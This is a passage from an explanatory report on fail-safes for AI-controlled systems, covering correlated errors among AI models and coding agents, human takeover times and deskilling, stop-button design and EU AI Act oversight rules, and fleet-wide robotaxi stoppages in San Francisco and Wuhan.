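A standby with different software might have kept working. NATS's design document had covered duplicate waypoint codes. The programmers missed that condition, but a second team working from the same document might have included it. NATS told the panel that the main obstacle to using different software was the cost of developing, integrating and checking it. The panel recommended that NATS review its policy on which systems have diverse software.

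### Do separately written programs fail separately?

With AI coding tools, second and third versions of a program take much less work to write, though not necessarily less work to check. In the classic 1986 test of whether such versions fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 programmers the same specification for a missile-launch decision. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

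Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 programs that passed an initial screening and ran each on a million test cases. On 429 cases, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

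Majority voting still reduced the average number of failed cases, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed, while the rest failed on an average of about 416 cases, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting therefore removed most individual mistakes but not the shared one, so a designer who happens to choose three programs with the same mistake gains almost nothing.

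A broader study gives a less favorable result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24 percent when one model wrote all five. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where a backup is most likely to be needed.

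### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

An AI channel runs a model while the machine is operating, so the main concern is whether different models err on the same inputs. Most of the large experiments test language models on answering questions, a very different task from steering a car. They are still useful because researchers can compare many models on thousands of identical inputs.

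Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A system that requires two channels to agree would miss such shared errors, because it detects an error only when the channels' outputs differ.

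More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, where two good models both give the correct answer and are marked wrong. Still, the best two models on the market may not make a good pair. Using different suppliers also does little by itself to reduce shared errors. After accounting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies.

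The correlation between two channels' failures can be put directly into the arithmetic of joint failure. If both channels fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation *r*, then:

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

When *p* is small, *r* has almost the same effect as β, so a correlation of 0.1 again gives about one joint failure in 10,000 demands. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) measured this kind of correlation between models on 500 everyday calculation problems. The highest value for any two models was 0.65, and one model had correlations of roughly 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others. If those values applied to channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, a pair would fail together about once in 1,500 to 2,600 demands. They may not apply, because the benchmark's problems were hard enough to produce many errors, and rare failures could have different causes.

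Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies estimated probabilities for 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53 percent when the correlation is 0.2.

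Voting can even do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The comparison understates the value of voting a little, because the group included weaker models that a designer would exclude, and because the researchers could identify the best model only after marking the answers.

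### What different models and cameras add

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested a setup closer to a driverless car. They collected 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a simulated car and compared object detectors, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. One detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong in about 19 percent of cases. YOLOv8n and an older model from the same family were both wrong in about 16 percent. YOLOv8n and FCOS, which has a different design, were both wrong in 8 percent.

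A low rate of shared errors doesn't guarantee a good result, because the system still has to choose between detectors when they disagree. The team tried three rules for combining detectors and scored the results by mean average precision, a standard measure on which 1 is perfect. The best single detector scored 0.588. Four different detectors scored 0.609 when the system kept every object that at least two had found, but 0.493 when all four had to agree. Requiring all four to agree means the system ignores a pedestrian whom even one detector missed. For emergency braking, it may be safer to act when any one detector finds something, though this produces more false alarms.

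Using more cameras lowered the score. The center camera alone scored 0.522, and all five together scored 0.387 even under the most inclusive rule. This is partly because the test scored the side cameras on objects visible from the center. But cameras mounted within about a meter of each other also face the same fog and glare, and all five feed the same model.

There is less evidence on whether using different training data helps. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends training channels on different subsets of data or with different designs, and describes combining models that make independent errors. The results above suggest that errors are unlikely to be independent. None of those experiments changed only the training data, so they don't show how much that change would help.

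Using different models also provides little protection against a bad input that they all receive. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives examples such as a corrupted search index or shared sensor data, which can mislead several different models at once. The UK failure had the same weakness because both systems received the same flight plan. An air traffic system can withhold from its backup the flight plan that stopped the main channel, but a car's backup channel still has to handle the road ahead.

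### Different sensors and methods without AI

Separate sensors can help keep the main channel and the safety channel from failing together. Radar, lidar and cameras work on different physical principles, so darkness that blinds a camera leaves lidar almost unaffected. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if the safety channel relies on the main channel's picture of the road, it cannot protect a pedestrian missing from that picture. They suggest giving the safety channel its own sensors, or at least its own perception software. The safety channel can be simpler than the main channel because it only has to detect that something is there, not identify it as a bicycle or a pedestrian.

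Combining the sensors can introduce faults of its own. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then kept reclassifying her, switching between vehicle and "other" and later to bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a particularly poor method of combining the sensors and say that newer methods are better, but they add that nobody yet knows how to guarantee the newer methods' behavior.

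A channel that uses no AI differs more from the main channel, since the two can't share training data. The lidar program in Perception Simplex, for example, detects obstacles by their geometry. Its errors should therefore have less in common with a neural network's, although mud on a shared lidar unit would still affect both. The drawback is that such a channel can do less. The lidar program can detect only that an obstacle exists, and its only response is a full stop, as Bansal and colleagues note.

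Bloomfield and Rushby propose layering AI and non-AI channels, as nuclear plants layer conventional software. A plant has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds while it continues to run, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a much higher standard. In a car, the main AI component would drive, a different AI system would watch for danger, and a conventional emergency system would act last. If the main component identified a distant object as a cardboard box and planned to drive over it, the second system could change lanes early, before the emergency system had to brake hard.

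Suppose the main component makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, and the second AI system catches four out of five of these errors. The emergency system then has to act once every 5,000 hours instead of once every 1,000. Engineers can check that improvement by counting interventions across a fleet, which is far easier than proving that the two AI systems almost never fail together. The safety claim would depend on the emergency system, so the two AI systems would not need to be independent.

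An aircraft's last layer has to be a conventional controller that can keep it flying, and probably land it, without the AI component. If nobody can build such a controller for a task, the safety claim has to depend partly on AI channels whose joint failure rate nobody can establish.

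## People as the backup, and the stop button

Where engineers can't build a machine fallback they trust, they often rely on a person, such as a driver who takes the wheel, a doctor who works unaided or an operator who presses a stop button. Like any other backup, a person has a response time and a failure rate, and both depend heavily on what the person was doing before the failure.

### From alarm to control

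*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides a driver's takeover into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. The driver has to notice the alarm, understand the situation, take control and then act well.

A silent failure gives the operator no warning. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift with an AI system that should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, but the system doesn't recognize the person and the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver can still brake, but only if already watching.

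For a driver taking over from an automated system, understanding the situation is harder than grabbing the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. Some found that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Hands on the wheel are therefore weak evidence that the driver knows what to do. Drivers with too little time also tend to overreact, for example by braking or steering too sharply.

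### How long drivers take

Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. In one analysis in their review, the mean across 520 cases from the research literature was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another, the mean across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers was 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers may have been quicker because many were trained testers who were already watching the road. Results from driving simulators can also differ substantially from those in real cars.

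A mean says little about the slowest drivers, whom a fail-safe also has to protect. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer. A lognormal distribution has this shape. If *T* is the takeover time and *b* is the time budget (the time between the request and the point where the car can no longer cope), the share of drivers who respond too late is:

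P(T > b) = 1 − Φ( (ln b − ln m) / s )

Here *m* is the median takeover time, *s* measures the spread, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table uses illustrative values of *m* = 2.3 seconds and *s* = 0.58, which give a mean of 2.72 seconds.

| Time budget | Distance covered at 30 meters per second | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 90 meters | 32% |
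| 5 seconds | 150 meters | 9% |
| 7 seconds | 210 meters | 2.7% |
| 10 seconds | 300 meters | 0.6% |
| 15 seconds | 450 meters | 0.06% |

Researchers commonly allow drivers 7 seconds to respond. In this example, one driver in 37 would still have done nothing by then. If 5 percent of the others did the wrong thing, the human fallback would fail about 7.6 percent of the time, or once in 13 demands, compared with once in 1,000 for the machine channels in the earlier example.

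After their first input, drivers also need time to steer or brake safely, which Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer. In one experiment they cite, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the researchers' limit. With the illustrative figures above, about a third of drivers given 7 seconds would have less than 4 seconds left when they first acted. Across the studies that recommended a budget, the buffer averaged 6 seconds and the takeover 2.65 seconds.

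Those recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies tested different drivers and situations. One study found that 7 seconds was too long at 80 kilometers per hour but suitable between 100 and 130. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. But drivers may ignore a very early request because they think it is a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. This would require reliable information about the driver.

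Real cars may give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two vehicles in situations they couldn't handle. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other did so 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request and took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would act about two seconds after the car had left the lane.

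The problem is worse when the AI component fails completely. A car approaching the end of its permitted area can alert the driver in advance, but one whose driving computer crashes cannot. The driver then has time to take over only if something else keeps the car in its lane. A fast-moving vehicle with a human fallback therefore needs a machine fallback as well, at least for the first ten seconds or so.

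### The idle driver

When a car is driving itself, the driver can be slower to take back control, whether they keep watching the road or do something else. Liang and colleagues explain that long periods of passive monitoring can cause fatigue, which lowers alertness and can turn into drowsiness. Activities such as reading or watching a film also tend to lengthen takeover times, especially if they are mentally demanding.

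The Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver whose job was to watch the road. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. Telling drivers to pay attention does little to prevent this, because the car seldom gives them a reason to. An eye-tracking camera can detect a driver who looks away, but has more trouble detecting one who looks at the road while thinking about something else.

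### Do people lose the skill?

People who respond in time may still be out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers then switched the AI on or off according to the date. The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 procedures with the new system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

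The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unassisted procedures before their centers introduced the AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterward. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Detection fell at all four centers, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same.

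The study has serious limits. It did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and it lacked data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this heavier workload could explain the drop. The largest falls came at the two centers with the highest starting rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average anyway.

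Pedersen, Mori and colleagues ran a more direct test in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The team counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so the Norwegian and Polish percentages are not directly comparable.

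| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group showed a significant lasting change. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using AI were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker because some did very few procedures in the last stage.

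Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish situation is more relevant to a fail-safe, because an outage affects people who still use the AI regularly and don't have months to readjust. Unlike people working with a system that fails silently, the Polish doctors at least knew when the AI was off.

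Other evidence is thin. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the Norwegian team cites, found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, though the doctors may have improved with time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI later performed better on quality measures, but it studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

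van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is missing or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of performance with and without it. But the Polish doctors did nearly half their procedures without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, time without it was not enough to prevent it, and practice may need to include feedback on what the doctor missed. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

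Loss of skill could be worse when the AI does the whole task. A doctor using a polyp detector still guides the camera and looks at the screen, while a passenger in a driverless car gets no driving practice.

### What a stop function should do

A stop button requires less skill than a takeover because the operator only has to notice a problem and press the button. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalog led by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, lists five properties the stop function should have. It adapts the list from ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, and applies it to AI systems that could injure people or cause very high financial damage.

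1. The stop has priority over all other functions, so no command from the AI component can cancel it.
2. It removes the hazards from the parts the system controls, for example by braking a robot arm and cutting the power to its motors.
3. It gives people a means to control the remaining hazards, such as a hand release for an arm that is pinning someone.
4. It stays active until someone resets it, so the machine doesn't start again when the operator lets go of the button.
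5. Only an explicit confirmation resets it. Closing a safety gate or rebooting the computer is not enough.

It can be as important for a system to stay stopped as to stop in the first place. If the Cruise robotaxi had stayed where it first stopped until a person reset it, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. However, the same rule would also leave cars blocking traffic after minor collisions.

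The stop should work independently of the AI component's own software. If the button only sends a message to the program that runs the model, that program may respond too late if it is busy, or never if it has frozen. An industrial emergency stop uses a separate safety circuit to cut the motors' power, either at once or after controlled braking. A wireless button must also send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, so that the machine stops if the radio link is lost. A software agent should be stopped by revoking its passwords and network access from another computer, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent carries it out.

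Even a well-built stop button is slow because a person has to press it. Suppose an operator needs one second to notice a robot arm moving the wrong way and press the button. At 1.5 meters per second, the arm travels 1.5 meters before it starts to brake. The button may therefore come too late to prevent the first blow, though it can keep the arm from continuing to crush someone. Software can act even faster. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) points out that an autonomous AI component's errors spread at machine speed, so the damage can grow before a human can intervene.

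### When pressing the button causes harm

Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown can itself be risky, because a danger may persist or grow while the system does nothing. If an AI component adjusts a hospital ventilator, for example, stopping the whole machine would stop the patient's air supply. A surgical robot that freezes while clamping a blood vessel may be safe for a minute, but staff need a way to free the instrument and finish the operation by hand. A passenger who stops a driverless bus on a railway crossing puts everyone on board in danger.

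One solution is to provide two controls. The first disconnects the AI component and switches to a simple fallback, such as fixed settings on the ventilator. The second stops the machine. Aircraft already work roughly this way, since a pilot can disconnect the autopilot without shutting down the engines. But an operator in a panic may press the wrong button, so the controls should look and feel different, and operators should practice with both.

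The catalog requires evidence that developers have taught users how to intervene and what the consequences may be. It also requires a detailed justification if only certain people may use the stop. Letting anyone press it saves time when a bystander is the first to see the danger, but makes needless stops more likely. There is a strong case for letting anyone stop a robot arm, where an extra stop usually means only lost production. For the ventilator, limiting the control to trained staff seems reasonable.

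### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions;
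- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state.

Because the law mentions a safe state, it requires more than an off switch. But it doesn't specify how quickly the system must stop, whether the stop must work independently of the AI software, or whether the system must stay stopped until someone resets it. A button could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 14 but lack several properties in the Fraunhofer catalog. The requirement on automation bias is also modest, since people can be aware of the bias and still have it.

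Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. However, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies have published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply until December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into certain regulated products.

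Article 14 will mostly not apply directly to industrial robots. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved amendments that avoid overlapping rules for machinery, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' protections uncertain, because the European Commission has until August 2028 to add the AI safeguards to machinery law. Robots will still have to meet the emergency-stop requirements already in European machinery law. The uncertainty concerns newer protections, such as helping workers recognize when an AI safety system is unreliable.

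### Is a person a good safeguard?

A person can respond to a failure that the designers didn't anticipate. In the Cruise crash, for example, an attentive human driver would probably have checked what the car had hit before moving again. People also learn about the world differently from AI components, so a person and an AI component are less likely to make the same mistake than two models trained on similar data. That advantage shrinks if the person sees only what the AI component sees, because an operator watching the same muddy camera will miss the same pedestrian.

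The argument against relying on people is that they get less practice and trust the AI component more as it improves. Suppose an AI component fails once in 10,000 hours and its human backup misses 7.6 percent of those failures, as in the earlier example. Both then fail together about once in 130,000 hours. If a new version fails only once in 100,000 hours, but the person has grown so used to it that they miss 40 percent of the failures, both fail together about once in 250,000 hours. The tenfold improvement in the AI component has made the system only about twice as safe. A safety case that still used the 7.6 percent figure would give an interval of 1.3 million hours between such failures.

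In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Naming a person as the backup can also shift the blame for a poor design onto whoever was on duty. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility should stay with the companies that design, make and deploy the technology. That seems right when the person had half a second to respond or received no alarm.

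Which side is right in a given case probably depends mostly on how much time the person has. An operator with ten minutes and a stable machine can use judgment that no simple controller has, but an idle driver with five seconds has little chance to use it, so the machine should reach a safe state first and then let the person decide what happens next. Robotaxi companies already use remote staff partly in this way, to provide guidance when a car has stopped and can't determine how to continue. The UN rules similarly don't allow a car with a fallback user to depend on that person responding.

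## When every vehicle in a fleet fails at once

A remote assistant can quickly free one stopped robotaxi, but is little help to a car waiting for assistance behind hundreds of others. When a whole fleet stops, the harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars.

Suppose a recovery crew can clear ten cars an hour. If ten cars stop at once, they block the road for about 5 car-hours in total. If a hundred stop, the last one waits ten hours and the total is about 500 car-hours. Street closures also grow faster than the number of stopped cars. On a street with two lanes in one direction, one stopped car leaves a lane free, but two side by side close the street. If each lane has a 1 percent chance of containing a stopped car, independently of the other, about one such street in 10,000 closes. If the chance is 10 percent, one in 100 closes. Real failures can be worse because cars tend to stop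 at the same busy junctions, where they also block the tow trucks.

The best place to stop also changes when the whole fleet fails. In the earlier example of a faulty van with working sensors, stopping in the lane was better than pulling onto the shoulder only if help came within about five minutes. A company might manage that on an ordinary day but take hours when its whole fleet stops. A rule designed for single failures would then stop every vehicle in its lane when the shoulder would be better.

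### What the cars share

| Shared dependency | How it can stop many cars |
|---|---|
| Software version | An update contains a fault, or every car misjudges the same unusual situation |
| Cloud service | The cars lose a central computer system they rely on |
| Mobile network | The cars can't reach the cloud service or the remote staff |
| Street infrastructure | Traffic lights go dark or roads flood |
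| Remote staff | More cars ask for help than the staff can answer |

Unless the software is at fault, each car may be working perfectly, so duplicating its brakes and computers would not help. The systems the cars depend on can also fail together. A power cut can darken traffic lights, disrupt the mobile network and overwhelm the remote staff, so it can disable the fallback just when the cars need it. This is a common-cause failure, like those that defeat backup channels.

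### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the customers the utility PG&E serves there (Fortune, 2025). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

A filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities regulator gives the fullest account of what followed. The company designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross. Signals began failing around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to rise far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for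 them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to its depots.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so the AI component could usually handle them. The bottleneck was a safety check that Waymo had introduced when its fleet was much smaller. The check had worked in smaller outages, but Waymo had not adapted it to the larger fleet.

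Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Only 829 of its cars entered the area, so some stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which treats each stop as a separate car. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the other 60 or so. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The count is also a poor measure of how badly the cars blocked traffic, because it treats a two-minute stop the same as a fifty-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

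The harm to emergency services is clearer. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in their way, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The city's emergency director told the hearing that responders had to move many cars themselves, while Waymo said it knew of two such cases.

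Waymo told the hearing that it had not stopped the service at once because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had also been too optimistic. Both were understandable reasons to keep the service running, but doing so let the queue of requests grow.

The mobile network's role in the failure is uncertain. Soon after the power cut, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their connection to the remote staff. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by the website Lightsource said the delays were partly due to the outage's effect on "local connectivity". The company's later filing attributes the slow answers to the number of requests and doesn't mention the network.

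### The queue for remote help

Waymo's remote assistants advise the car but do not drive it, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). One assistant for every 43 cars may be plenty when cars seldom ask for help and do so at different times, but a power cut makes them ask at the same time.

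For illustration, suppose 40 assistants take 30 seconds per request, so they clear 80 a minute. If requests arrive at 75 a minute, they can keep up. If requests arrive at 120 a minute, the backlog after *t* minutes is:

backlog = (120 − 80) × *t*

After half an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, so a new request has to wait 1,200 / 80 = 15 minutes. In a real fleet, the backlog would eventually level off because a waiting car makes no new requests, but by then a large part of the fleet would be standing still. Even if requests fell back to 20 a minute after that half hour, the assistants would need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

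Adding 20 assistants would prevent this backlog, but they would have little to do on most days. Cutting requests by a third would work as well. An early warning also helps. After five minutes the backlog is only 200 requests and the wait is two and a half minutes, so a company that acts then can stop sending cars into the area before most of them get stuck.

The order in which staff answer the cars also matters. Law professor Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that poor handling of the queue made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. If ten cars stand in line and the first to request help is at the back, answering it promptly achieves nothing because it has nowhere to go. It would be better to answer the car at the front first, and to put any car blocking an ambulance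 ahead of them all. That requires software that treats the fleet as one system instead of handling each car separately.

Outsiders can't run this calculation for a real fleet. When US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about remote assistance, none disclosed how often their staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The number of assistants per car is not very informative without that rate.

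### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

After the power cut, Waymo added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals, which allows earlier action on the queue. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request fewer confirmations. The company told the city that it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

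These changes address the cause of the December failure. The next two jams had different causes, so they show little about how the cars would now handle a blackout, but they do test whether Waymo had become better at handling fleet-wide problems.

On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The mayor wrote that the cars had struggled with the crowds even before the show and were blocking key streets and trapping shuttle buses by the end. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, in which some cars used up their charge while idling, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026).

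The flat batteries exposed a weakness that the December changes did not address. A robotaxi uses power even when it isn't moving, so like a hovering drone, it can wait only until its battery runs out. If a car has 6 kilowatt-hours left and its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, it can wait two hours. After that, an answer from a remote assistant can't get it moving, and it needs a tow truck, which may be stuck in the same jam. A fleet therefore needs a rule that sends cars away, or at least switches off most of their equipment, while they still have enough charge to leave.

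On November 18, a storm flooded parts of the city. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from a manhole (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Stopping is sensible for a single car that can't judge the water's depth, but this one blocked one of the few lanes on the street that other drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere posted that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half, and that he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling at once.

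Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The smaller fleet probably limited the disruption, though the reports don't give a full count of stalled cars to compare with December's. The passenger's experience suggests support could still become overloaded.

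Waymo acted earlier before the next storm, announcing on November 22 that it would pause its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. the following day because of the forecast (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). This is probably the safest way to stop a fleet, since the cars are already parked when the trouble begins. It works only for trouble that somebody can forecast, which excludes earthquakes and substation fires.

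### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper, as Reuters notes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

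Some cars stopped on fast roads. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car halted on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, so that a trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main roadway only after its emergency call system responded. Police said nobody was hurt, though online videos appeared to show that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

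Accounts of the cause differ in how much weight they deserve:

- **The police** gave a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing.
- **Apollo Go** told passengers that there was a network problem, in an automated message and through customer service. Neither gave any details.
- **Zhu Xichan**, a professor at Tongji University, thought that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central systems, and that a fault in the driving software was less likely. This was an inference from the fact that so many had stopped together.
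- **Later Chinese articles**, such as 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), describe a lost cloud connection as the established cause but give no source.

In early September, Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If Zhu is right, the cars could still sense their surroundings, steer and brake when they stopped, and the failure was in the choice of safe state. A car that has lost only its connection should usually be able to reach the roadside by itself, which Zhu says the cars ideally would have done. Stopping in the lane would make more sense if the driving software had failed. Without knowing the cause, other companies can't tell which of these problems to look for in their own fleets.

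The government's response is also only partly public. In late April, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Star and based on unnamed sources, reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, which prevented companies from enlarging their fleets or expanding to new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. In July, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that some cities were gradually issuing permits again after an industry-wide safety review that ended in late June (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026).

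Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stopped the day after the outage. In August, about four months later, users reported that they could order cars again in some suburban districts.

### Making decisions on board

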